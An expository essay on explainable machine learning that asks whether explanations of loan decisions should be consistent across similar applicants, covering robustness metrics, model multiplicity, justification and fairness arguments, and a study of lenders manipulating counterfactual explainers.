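# Whether model explanations should be consistent across similar cases

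## Explanations of single decisions, and what it means for them to be consistent

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past data, that turns a description of a case (the input) into an output. When a bank uses one to screen loan applications, the input is a list of features such as income, savings and age, and the output is a score or a yes or no. Many models contain so many adjustable numbers that nobody can follow the whole calculation. Researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that take a model and one input and return an explanation of the model's output for that input. Such an explanation covers a single decision, not the model as a whole.

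But a bank runs its explainer on thousands of applications, and two almost identical applicants who were both turned down can receive very different explanations. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Some argue that people take these explanations as reasons for the decision, and that reasons should not vary widely between similar applicants. Others argue that an explainer should show what the model did, even when that varies widely between similar applicants. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what the explanations look like and what "consistent" means, because the literature uses that word and its near-synonyms for at least four different properties.

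### Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose a credit model scores applicants out of 100, the average applicant scores 60, and one applicant scores 45. An attribution might put −12 on her income, −5 on her savings and +2 on her years in the same job, which add up to −15, the difference between her score and the average. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, in which the explainer receives a model and an input with n features and returns n numbers. For some explainers, these numbers measure how sensitive the output is to each feature; for others, they divide the output among the features. The two best-known explainers of this type are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex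 model's behaviour around the input, and SHAP, which divides the output using a formula from cooperative game theory. The credit example is in SHAP's style.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In its general form, the explanation gives the original values of certain variables and the output the model would have returned if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The explanation shows only how the output depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works internally. It also serves as advice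 on recourse, the action a person can take to get a different decision, which makes it attractive in lending.

Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) define it as finding, for a model M and an input x, the x′ that minimises cost(x, x′) subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x), where the cost is some measure of how far x′ is from x. If we picture applicants as points on a map, the decision boundary is the set of points where the model's decision flips, and the explainer looks for the nearest point on the other side.

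Wachter and colleagues pointed out that many counterfactuals can hold for one decision, and that a few varied ones may help the applicant more than the closest one alone. An explainer that returns only the closest can give two similar applicants different counterfactuals.

### Four properties that share a few names

An explainer run twice on the same applicant may give different explanations, because LIME and SHAP draw random samples and DiCE, an explainer built for counterfactuals, uses random perturbations. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran all three 50 times per case to measure how far down the list of features the ranking could be trusted. SHAP's scores hardly changed between runs on two of the four data sets, while DiCE's rankings on another were about as unreliable as those of an explainer that returned random numbers.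 A bank can suppress this variation by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, so that each applicant gets the same explanation every time, but two different applicants may still get explanations that have nothing in common.

The next comparison is between similar inputs under one model. The applicant varies while the model stays fixed, and the explainer may be deterministic. For counterfactuals, Jiang and colleagues require that if two inputs x₁ and x₂ are similar and M(x₁) = M(x₂), then their counterfactuals x₁′ and x₂′ are also similar.

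Explanations can also be compared across models for the same applicant. Many models can predict about equally well but work differently inside, which is called model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Two banks might train equally accurate models on the same records and both decline the same person, with one explanation pointing to income and the other to savings. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, want explanations to be comparable here too, because an explanation should ideally reflect the phenomenon being modelled and not an artefact of one model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, reject this requirement because models that make the same predictions can reach them in different ways, so nobody should expect their explanations to match. This seems right if an explanation is supposed to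 describe the model, since forcing a match would probably misdescribe at least one of the two.

Finally, advice can be consistent in the sense that it still works after the model is retrained. Mishra and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is told that earning 10,000 more would secure the loan. The applicant earns it and reapplies, but the lender has since updated the model, which may not approve the loan. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) proposes a score for how well a recommendation withstands such changes, computed from the model's output at the recommended point and at points scattered around it. A recommendation well inside the approval region should remain valid after small changes to the model. Most of the methods that Jiang and colleagues surveyed aim at this property. A closely related property is that the advice still works when the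 applicant narrowly misses the target.

An example from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, shows how easily one person can want two of these things at once. A 32-year-old with an income of 50,000 dollars and 4,000 in her account learns that she should raise the balance to 14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, and so assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that other people in their early thirties, with similar incomes and small balances, hear roughly the same advice. The former assumption is about her own future and the latter about her neighbours. (The formal version that Günther and colleagues give of the latter is a little weaker than it sounds: it requires that the same change would work for everyone in a range around her, not that the explainer would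 recommend it to them.)

The terms used for these properties don't reliably distinguish them. Mishra and colleagues complain that authors use "sensitivity", "robustness" and "stability" for overlapping ideas, and in two of the works above, "consistent" refers to a different property altogether.

| Property | What varies | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Same input explained twice | Random draws inside the explainer | "stable" (Sokol and Flach); "consistency" (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
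| Similar inputs under one model | The input | "consistent" (Sokol and Flach); "continuity" (Dembinsky and colleagues); "robustness against input changes" (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Same input under different models | The model | "consistent" (Sokol and Flach); "robustness against model multiplicity" (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Advice that survives retraining | The model, over time | "counterfactual stability" (*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*); "robustness against model changes" (Jiang and colleagues) |

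The dispute over justification and fairness is about similar inputs to one model. From here on, "consistency" means only that one model gives similar explanations for similar inputs with the same output.

### Putting a number on inconsistency

Two definitions turn this into something one can compute. The older one comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, who borrowed it from calculus, where a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. Their local Lipschitz ratio is

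$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2}$$

Here f is the explainer, not the model, and f(xᵢ) is its explanation for the input xᵢ, written as a list of numbers. B_ε(xᵢ) is the set of all inputs within distance ε of xᵢ, and xⱼ is any other input in that set. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for straight-line distance. The numerator is the distance between the two explanations, the denominator is the distance between the two inputs, and the maximum picks out the neighbour for which the explanation changes most per unit of change in the input.

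The comparison is limited to a ball around the case being explained because nobody expects very distant cases to have the same explanation. For data in which small continuous changes make little sense, such as data with categorical features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict xⱼ to real cases in the data set that lie within ε of the case being explained. They also say that no value of the ratio is ideal everywhere, and they use it to compare explainers rather than to pass or fail them.

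Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, take an average where the Lipschitz ratio takes the worst case. Their local instability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\epsilon(x_{\text{orig}})} \left[ d(x_{\text{cf}}, x'_{\text{cf}}) \right]$$

The input to be explained is x_orig, and x_cf is its counterfactual. p_ε(x_orig) is a recipe for making randomly perturbed copies of the input, x is one such copy, and x′_cf is that copy's counterfactual. The function d measures the distance between the two counterfactuals, and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all the copies the recipe might produce. A lower average distance is better. Artelt and colleagues try three recipes: bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise on every feature, uniform noise within fixed limits, and masking, which sets a few features to zero. Noise occasionally moves a copy across the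 decision boundary, in which case the definition uses the counterfactual that leads back across it. Those copies fall outside consistency as defined above because their output has changed.

A score of zero is not a sensible target, because a counterfactual keeps the features that the explainer doesn't change. If the applicant's savings shift slightly, the savings in the counterfactual shift too. Artelt and colleagues prove that for a linear model, whose decision boundary is flat, adding standard Gaussian noise to the features gives an expected squared distance between the original and new counterfactuals of one less than the number of features. This is because the nearest counterfactual cancels the noise perpendicular to the boundary and keeps the noise in every other direction.

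The same averaging works for feature attributions. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) converts the expected drift of an attribution under small Gaussian noise into a score, where 1 means no drift.

### Two applicants, one rule

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income of at least 50,000 or savings of at least 20,000. Two applicants meet neither threshold.

| | Income | Savings | Missing income | Missing savings | Nearest approval |
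|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 41 | 10.5 | 9 | 9.5 | income 50, savings 10.5 |
| Applicant B | 40.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 9 | income 40.5, savings 20 |

The explainer returns the closest counterfactual, counting a thousand of income and a thousand of savings as equally large changes. Applicant A learns that 9 thousand more in income would have secured the loan, while applicant B learns that 9 thousand more in savings would have.

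The applicants differ by 0.5 on each feature, which puts them √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 apart. Their counterfactuals differ by 9.5 on each feature and are √(9.5² + 9.5²) ≈ 13.4 apart. Dividing the one by the other gives a ratio of 19: the explanation moved nineteen times as far as the applicant did. (If one compares the recommended changes instead of the points they lead to, the ratio is 18.)

A can have a neighbour that gives a higher ratio than B does. The two routes to approval are equally long for anyone whose income exceeds their savings by exactly 30, and A and B are on opposite sides of that line. An applicant just across the line from A, about 0.35 away, gets the same type of advice as B, and the ratio for that pair is about 37.5. This is the local Lipschitz ratio at A for a ball of radius 1. For an applicant with income 45 and savings 5, who is far from the line, the local ratio is 1.

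Local instability is less extreme at the same point because it averages over all of A's near neighbours, most of whom get the same advice as A, while the maximum reflects only the jump to different advice. Adding uniform noise of up to 1 in either direction to both of A's features switches about 28 per cent of the perturbed copies from income advice to savings advice. The expected distance between counterfactuals is about 4.1, compared with 0.5 for the applicant with income 45 and savings 5.

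Both explanations are true, since A would have been approved with an income of 50 and B with savings of 20. Both are also minimal, since no smaller change would have got either applicant approved. The two changes are the same size, 9, which makes this a milder case than the one Artelt and colleagues worry about, where one of two financially similar applicants needs a slightly higher income and the other needs a much higher income and other changes too. The lender could tell both applicants about both routes, the kind of remedy that *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) develops, but an explainer that gives each person one closest counterfactual will give A and B different explanations.

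*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes neighbouring cases with very different counterfactuals and notes that it is often unclear whether the difference comes from a fragile explainer or from an ordinary bend in the decision boundary. Here we can tell, because the lender's rule is written out in full. The boundary has a corner, A and B are on opposite sides of the line that runs into it, and the explainer is faithful, meaning that it correctly reported what the model did in both cases. Does the lender still owe A and B the same explanation when each already has a true one?

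## The argument that inconsistent explanations cannot justify decisions

When a bank turns down an applicant and explains why, the applicant will probably take the explanation as the bank's reason for the decision. Suppose two applicants are almost identical, but the bank tells applicant A that it refused her because of her income and applicant B that it refused him because of his savings. They might well wonder whether the bank had a good reason at all. The core of the argument from justification is that people take explanations as justifications, and a justification should not change radically between similar cases, so an explanation should not either.

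Researchers who work on counterfactuals trace the argument to Hancox-Li's *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (2020). But that paper is mostly about a different property, and the argument appears in it only in pieces.

### What Hancox-Li wrote and what others took from it

The argument's familiar wording comes from later work. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* lists "user justifiability" among the motives for consistency. Two similar users would expect similar explanations, and a user may be surprised if a minor change in her details produces a completely different one. Jiang and colleagues write that explanations for similar inputs "should not differ radically", to improve the justifiability of the explanations. Both papers cite Hancox-Li, and neither specifies whether the decision or the explanation needs justifying. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under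 Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) illustrates the requirement with two loan applicants who have nearly identical finances, are both rejected and should therefore get similar counterfactuals.

Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if people can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent, for instance with different explainers or from different models that predict equally well. This differs from consistency, which concerns one model and two similar inputs.

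In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) set two requirements for a trustworthy explanation. Each explainer must give similar explanations for similar cases, because otherwise its agreement with other explainers might be a fluke. Different explainers must also agree, because explainers that are each consistent may still contradict one another. Schuster and Boge add that an explainer should give distinct explanations for distinct cases. Otherwise, an explainer that gave every applicant the same explanation would count as perfectly consistent.

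### Convergence as a sign of real patterns

Hancox-Li argues that convergence matters to the extent that we want to learn from explanations about the world as well as the model. An explanation might cover how the output depends on the input near one case, how the model works overall, or what change to the input would alter the output. It might also cover how the model captures real patterns, such as the tendency of people who repaid earlier loans to repay the next one. Hancox-Li says we need convergence for explanations of real patterns.

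The reasoning comes from an idea usually credited to the biologist Richard Levins and developed by philosophers of science. If several models with different assumptions give the same result, the result doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ. If a result still holds after small changes to the data, small errors in the data probably didn't produce it. Several independent methods are also unlikely to all be wrong. If three methods each have a 20 per cent chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent, which is lower than the chance of error for a single method that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

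The multiplication works only if the methods are independent, and Hancox-Li leaves open whether equally accurate models are, which is a serious gap. If a bank trains a hundred models on the same records, a flaw in the records can cause the same error in all of them. Their agreement would be good evidence of a pattern in the records but weaker evidence that the pattern exists in the world.

### Three worries about small changes

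Hancox-Li's discussion of consistency begins with experiments in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola slightly altered the inputs to complex models. The models' outputs stayed stable, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP often changed drastically. Hancox-Li gives three reasons to find this troubling.

The first is measurement error. No measurement is perfectly precise, and if two values within the margin of error lead to very different explanations, the error may determine which one the applicant receives. The bank recorded A's income as 41,000. If the true figure were 40,400 and the bank had recorded it correctly, she would have been advised to raise her savings instead. The bank would have refused her either way, so an error too small to affect the decision would have completely changed the advice.

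Hancox-Li also doubts that an erratic explainer captures the model. We normally expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially when it gives them the same output, so if the explanations differ sharply, the explainer may be at fault. LIME and SHAP only imitate how the model's output responds to its input near one case. Hancox-Li argues that we therefore can't check the model to find out which of two conflicting explanations describes it better. Schuster and Boge build on the same difficulty. Since researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare with, they have to rely on consistency and convergence as signs of reliability, although Schuster and Boge grant that consistency alone doesn't ensure correctness. In the case of A and B, however, we know that both explanations were correct.

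The remaining worry is that explanations which change abruptly between similar cases are less likely to reflect real patterns in the world. Apart from a few chaotic systems, similar phenomena usually have similar explanations, and a slight change to the input of a scientific model doesn't usually produce qualitatively different behaviour. This is the closest Hancox-Li comes to the rule that similar cases should get similar explanations. But it is an expectation about how the world works, which would apply just as well to explanations of tides or crop yields, and it doesn't establish what a bank owes the people it turns down.

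### Equally good models with different explanations

Hancox-Li's main example of explanations that fail to converge comes from *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019). Dong and Rudin used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. Their models could use six features: age, race, gender, prior criminal history, juvenile criminal history and current charge. The news organisation ProPublica had used the same data to study COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. ProPublica found a model that used race to predict COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Dong and Rudin object that another model might fit the scores equally well without using race.

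Instead of looking only for the best model, they therefore looked at all the models that came close to it. They call these the Rashomon set:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)\, L(f^*) \}$$

Here 𝓕 is a type of model, such as logistic regression, and L(f) is the loss of a model f, which measures how badly it predicts. f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is a small tolerance. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Dong and Rudin shuffle that feature's values among the defendants and divide the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, and 1.05 means it raises the loss by 5 per cent.

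Among the logistic regressions, the reliance ratio reached about 1.05 for race and about 1.13 for prior criminal history. Some good models didn't rely on race at all. The models that relied most on race had ratios of only 1.025 to 1.075 for criminal history, while those that relied most on criminal history relied less on race. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off.

A thought experiment by Dong and Rudin suggests how such a trade-off could arise. Suppose that people who have committed a crime are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race or age, but that courts are more likely to convict people who are young or black. Criminal record is then correlated with race and age in the data, and there might be three kinds of good model, one relying mainly on race, one on age and one on criminal record.

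Hancox-Li argues that we shouldn't pick one model from the set and present its explanation as *the* explanation, because race may be unimportant in that model and important in another. This is a good argument for convergence, but it has little to do with consistency, since the model varies in the example while the defendants stay the same. A logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight for everybody, so an attribution based on those weights will be very similar for two similar defendants. The explanations could be consistent within each model and still conflict between models.

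*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often produce conflicting feature attributions, and that counterfactuals computed for one model often fail on another. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) says that noisy prediction tasks often have more than one equally good model, and uses predicting reoffending as its example.

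### Two ways to fail as a justification

Hancox-Li discusses justification in a short passage about lay people. Suppose a lender has a hundred models that predict equally well. It picks one that is simple enough to read, uses it, and truthfully tells a refused applicant how the model works. Hancox-Li calls this "a form of miseducation". People who are denied something they want are likely to take the explanation as a justification, but it has two faults as a justification.

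One argument that inconsistent explanations cannot justify decisions is that we expect justifications to rest on real patterns in the world. If a bank turns people down for missing past repayments, we assume that people who have missed repayments really are less likely to repay. When explanations are inconsistent, we have no good evidence that any particular one reflects a real pattern.

The bank is also at fault for not disclosing the alternative explanations. If someone asks why the bank made its decision and gets one explanation, without being told that a hundred others would have served as well, she can fairly feel that the bank has withheld something crucial. Hancox-Li suggests that the conflicting explanations may be different views of one complicated interaction between features, and that a summary of them would give a fuller picture. An organisation that doesn't disclose the alternatives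 can also choose whichever model has the explanation its customers will like best.

In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Black, Raghavan and Barocas extend the problem from explanations to decisions. They distinguish models that give different predictions from models that reach the same predictions in different ways, and find a "crisis in justifiability" in both cases. If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, it is unclear why the applicant should have to accept the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) similarly says that such an applicant may have grounds to question the decision's fairness and objectivity.

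An applicant whom every model would have refused can still object to how the model reached that decision. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that make the same prediction for every applicant, although one model's explanation points to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. They also imagine an applicant who accepts that her explanation is valid and that no other explanation of the model would be easier to act on. A different model with identical predictions might still have given her an easier path to approval.

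Black and colleagues take a reply to this from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that no one is entitled to have a bank or an employer choose one particular model over an equally accurate one. Kim was defending employers who pick the less discriminatory of two models, and her argument seems right for that purpose. It also weakens the applicant's complaint that another model would have approved her. But it doesn't justify a bank in letting her believe that its model was the only reasonable one.

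Hancox-Li limits the claim. If we care only about a model's predictions, it may not matter whether its explanations reflect the world. It also may not matter when a company wants only to be accountable to its customers by showing them how the model processed their data, although Hancox-Li adds in a footnote that some kinds of accountability might require a model grounded in reality. Experienced data scientists already know that developers discard many models, and might find a full account of them excessive. Hancox-Li also says the paper has no room for a complete analysis of what an explanation needs if people will take it as a justification.

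The exception for accountability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A refused loan is the kind of case in which a company explains its decision in order to be accountable and the customer takes the explanation as a justification. Hancox-Li's passage on lay recipients suggests that the customer's reading should count for more, but the paper does not resolve this conflict.

### The argument in numbered steps

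Put together from these texts, the argument for consistency runs as follows.

1. People whom a model turns down tend to take the explanation as a justification of the decision. Hancox-Li asserts this and cites Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter's *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) in support.
2. If people are likely to take an explanation as a justification, it should meet the standards for one. Hancox-Li defends this briefly, on the ground that whoever gives an explanation ought to consider how the audience will interpret it.
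3. A justification should not change radically between similar cases with the same output. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* reports something like this as an expectation that users have, and Jiang and colleagues state it as Hancox-Li's view. None of the three works defends it.
4. Explainers sometimes give radically different explanations in such cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments support this for LIME and SHAP, and A and B are an example for counterfactuals.
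5. Therefore some explanations fall short of a standard that they should meet.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than it looks because it implies only that something is wrong with a pair of explanations, not which of the two the bank should change. The argument relies most on a premise that nobody has argued for. The first two premises have at least some support, but each has problems.

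### Do people take explanations as justifications?

Mittelstadt and colleagues link explanation to justification by drawing on research on ordinary conversation. When people explain something, they name causes and also defend the claim that those causes are true or relevant. Explaining therefore resembles arguing, and so does justifying. This shows less than Hancox-Li needs. An engineer who explains that a bridge collapsed because of rust will argue that rust was the cause, but isn't arguing that the collapse was justified. It is easier to move from explaining to justifying when the subject is a decision, because the causes of a human decision usually include someone's reasons for it. An applicant who hears "your income was too low" can easily take it as both an explanation and a justification.

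Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Biran and McKeown's distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes how the system arrived at its prediction, and a justification gives reasons to believe that the prediction is correct. A learns from her counterfactual that the model would have approved her at an income of 50,000, but this gives her no reason to believe that people who earn 41,000 tend to default.

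So the first premise may well describe a mistake, and Mittelstadt and colleagues treat it partly as a danger, because a company can offer a seemingly rational basis for an otherwise unjustifiable decision, and the recipient may then not contest it. If people respond this way, greater consistency could make things worse. Two friends who were both wrongly refused would compare their explanations, find that they matched, and be more inclined to accept them, though the decisions would be no better. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to help people debate and contest a decision, which is a different aim from making it look well founded.

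Their case is also theoretical. They draw on accounts of how people explain things to one another, and do not test how people respond when a bank's explainer gives them and their neighbours different explanations. Jiang and colleagues say that a lack of robustness could weaken the justifiability of counterfactuals, but they report that none of the studies they surveyed had run user experiments to test this.

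### Explanations of decisions that nobody can justify

According to the second premise, explanations must meet the standards for justifications. A difficulty for this premise comes from Lazar's (2022) *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, which is not about consistency. Lazar argues that those who govern others, including through computer systems, must be able to explain their decisions, because otherwise the public can't tell whether they are using their power legitimately. An explanation in this sense is an account of how and why a decision came about. A "mere justification" is an account of why it was permissible, and a "justifying explanation" covers both.

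Lazar argues that the powerful owe the public more than justifications. A decision can be right and still come from the wrong person or an improper procedure, and a justification alone wouldn't reveal this. The duty also shouldn't be limited to explanations that justify decisions, because people need explanations of unjustified decisions too, perhaps most of all. One of Lazar's examples is Robodebt, an automated system that sent debt notices to thousands of Australians it classified as having received too much in benefits. During a class action against the government, it emerged that the system had been averaging people's incomes under a rule that it should not have applied. This explanation was valuable because it showed that the debts had no justification.

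If a good explanation can expose a bad decision, an explanation isn't defective merely because it fails to justify the decision. The decision itself may be at fault. Suppose a lender's model treats similar applicants erratically. Explanations that vary just as erratically would be very useful for challenging its decisions, though useless for defending them. An explainer that smoothed out this variation would help the lender at the applicants' expense.

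Lazar's concern with robustness is that explanations should report how fragile a decision was. They should make clear whether a minor change in the input would have completely changed the outcome, and whether the engineer chose arbitrarily among several models that performed about equally well. This demand fits well with Hancox-Li's complaint about undisclosed alternatives, which also calls for disclosure, but it doesn't support the idea that the explanations themselves should be alike.

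How much of this applies to a bank is debatable. The duties Lazar describes apply to those who exercise governing power where the stakes are high, and they are owed first to the political community and only then to the individual. They require being able to explain on request, often about the system as a whole. A lender could meet them by publishing its rule and still send A and B explanations that have little in common. But the point about unjustified decisions doesn't depend on these duties, because a refused applicant has obvious reasons to want a true account of a bad decision.

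A weaker version of the second premise is defensible. If a bank knows that its customers will take an explanation as a justification, it shouldn't let them believe the decision is better supported than it is. It could avoid this by improving the explanation, saying plainly what the explanation leaves out, or changing the model.

### What the two faults mean for A and B

The remaining premise is that a justification should not change radically between similar cases. Someone could defend it by arguing that a reason that counts in one case must also count in the next, but Hancox-Li doesn't argue this way. The two faults Hancox-Li identifies might support the premise instead, and we can use the lender's rule to test whether they do.

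If borrowers in general repay when they have either enough income or enough savings to fall back on, and the lender has set both thresholds in about the right place, then A's and B's explanations reflect the same real pattern. They differ because there are two ways to be a safe borrower and each applicant is closer to a different one. A sharp difference between the explanations for similar applicants is often a sign that one of them reflects nothing real, but that would be the wrong conclusion in this case.

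The complaint about undisclosed alternatives is stronger. Hancox-Li is concerned with alternative models, but the complaint easily extends to alternative routes to approval under one model. A could also have got the loan with 9,500 more in savings, and B with 9,500 more in income, but the bank has told neither of them about these options.

Consistency alone wouldn't fix this. The bank could set its explainer to mention only income. A and B would then both learn that they need an income of 50,000, and their counterfactuals would be 0.5 apart instead of 13.4. But the bank would be hiding the savings route from both, including B, for whom it is shorter. Telling both applicants about both routes would answer the complaint and would also make the explanations consistent. A's objection on this ground is that her own explanation was incomplete, and she could make it even if B had never applied.

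## The argument that inconsistent explanations are unfair

An applicant needs someone to compare herself with before she can call her explanation unfair and not just incomplete. Applicant A sees from B's letter that the bank gave different advice to a man in nearly the same position, and asks why. She is relying on the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. The best-known mathematical version of that principle is about decisions, so applying it to explanations requires an argument.

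### From similar decisions to similar explanations

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted to prevent discrimination when a university or a bank classifies people. Equal approval rates for two groups were not enough for them, because the rates can match while individuals get blatantly unfair treatment. They compared people one pair at a time instead. Their principle, which researchers now call individual fairness, is that two people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar outcomes:

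$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them on a similarity measure chosen for the task, ideally in public and by a regulator. M is the decision procedure, which may involve chance, so Mx lists the probability of each outcome for x. D is the distance between two such lists. When the only outcomes are yes and no, D can be the difference in the probability of a yes. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, one may have a 60 per cent chance of a loan and the other 65 per cent, but not 70. Chance matters because a procedure that gives everyone a firm yes or no needs a cutoff, and people just either side of it get opposite decisions however similar they are.

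A lender could meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, so Dwork and colleagues look for the procedure that serves the lender best among those that meet it.

We can apply the condition to explanations by replacing M with the explainer, so that two explanations may differ no more than the two applicants do. This puts a cap of 1 on the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure, which the ratio of 19 for A and B far exceeds. The condition must be combined with another requirement, most obviously faithfulness, because an explainer that tells everyone the same thing would satisfy it.

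Fair decisions don't guarantee fair explanations. Dwork and colleagues point out that their fairness condition still holds after any later step that uses only the outcome, so a bank whose decisions met the condition could send the same letter to everyone it refused and still meet it. But an explainer also uses the applicant's details, so the guarantee doesn't cover its explanations.

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, apply the principle to counterfactuals. In their example, a model denies loans to a man and a woman with comparable finances. The man is told to raise his salary by 10,000, while the woman is told to add a co-signer and improve her credit score, with no mention of salary. They conclude that the discrepancy indicates bias. But the discrepancy alone doesn't establish bias, because A and B also got different advice from a rule that applies the same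 two thresholds to everyone and considers only income and savings.

The analogy also has a gap. Both applicants want the loan, so a lower chance of getting it leaves one of them worse off. Getting a different explanation doesn't necessarily harm either applicant, so someone who calls it unfair has to say what the applicant loses.

### Reasons, cost and quality

A bank customer whose explanation differs from that of a neighbour in a similar position might be worse off in three ways. The bank may have judged her by different standards. Its advice may take her more effort to follow than her neighbour's. Or people like her may get explanations that are less accurate or reliable than other people's. These complaints often appear together, but each can be true without the others.

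A and B can complain only about the reasons they were given, since both explanations are true and both applicants are 9,000 short. Their case shows that people given very different explanations can face equally difficult changes. Conversely, suppose the bank tells two people with identical finances to earn 9,000 more, and one of them can take extra shifts while the other looks after a parent every evening. The same explanation gives them very unequal recourse.

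*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) studies this problem with partly synthetic loan data in which people differ in what they can change. In one scenario, 90 per cent of white applicants but only 5 per cent of the others have the more favourable set of options. The paper concludes that fairness studies that ignore such differences can miss groups whose recourse doesn't work.

Inconsistency has less to do with cost than one might expect. Suppose we measure cost as the distance to the nearest approval, using the same measure as for the distance between applicants. Suppose also that everyone can change every feature. Then

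$$|c(x) - c(y)| \le d(x, y)$$

where c(x) is the cost for applicant x. This holds because B could always move to A's position first and then follow A's advice. B's cheapest route therefore can't cost more than A's plus the distance between them, and the same is true the other way round. A and B are 0.71 apart, so their costs could differ by at most 0.71, and in fact they don't differ at all. The closest counterfactuals of two neighbours can point in completely different directions, but they can't differ much in length.

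So when similar people do face very different amounts of effort, one of the assumptions has failed. The explainer may not have found the closest counterfactual. The effort may differ from the measured distance, as it does for the carer. Or the two people may differ in something they can't change, which the similarity measure leaves out.

### An explainer that misses the cheap route

Many explainers look for a counterfactual by starting at the applicant's own data and taking small steps, each bringing the search closer to a nearby approval. The search can get stuck where no small step helps, even though a much better counterfactual exists elsewhere. It might have found the better one from a slightly different starting point. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest lender could exploit this.

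A hypothetical lender secretly favours one group. An auditor checks its model by comparing the two groups' recourse, meaning the changes that would get a refused applicant approved. The model passes if the difference in the average size of these changes is below some threshold. The lender trains the model together with a small, fixed change to the input, called δ. In the first stage, the lender searches for a small δ that would move refused members of the favoured group to inputs the model approves, while keeping the model accurate. In the second stage, the lender holds δ fixed and adjusts the model until the explainer finds recourse of equal size for both groups on the true inputs, but much smaller recourse for the favoured group once δ is added. The lender can then show the auditor the larger recourse and give favoured applicants the smaller one. In one example, δ changes a man's age by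 half a year.

Slack and colleagues tried this with neural networks, four explainers and two data sets. Communities and Crime describes American communities, and the model predicts whether they have violent crime. The disadvantaged group there is communities with a black majority. In German Credit, which holds financial details of borrowers, it is women. Three of the eight results show the range:

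| Data set and explainer | Cost, disadvantaged group | Cost, favoured group | Cost, favoured group with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Communities and Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 |

In all eight cases, δ reduced the change needed for recourse by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.1. The manipulated models lost little accuracy. On Communities and Crime, they scored between 77.9 and 81.1 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for an unmanipulated model. The attack worked better on that dataset than on German Credit, probably because the explainer could change 99 features instead of 7.

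In the first row, the search with δ found approvals at an average distance of 1.76 from the same people's true data, so the ones it had found at 35.31 were far from the closest. The problem is the explainer's bad advice, and an explainer that consistently recommended the larger changes to everyone would be no better. Slack and colleagues therefore call for explainers that are guaranteed to find the best counterfactual, as well as for robust ones. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage in the first row's setting to a factor of 1.2, although accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent. Smaller models and searches over fewer features also helped.

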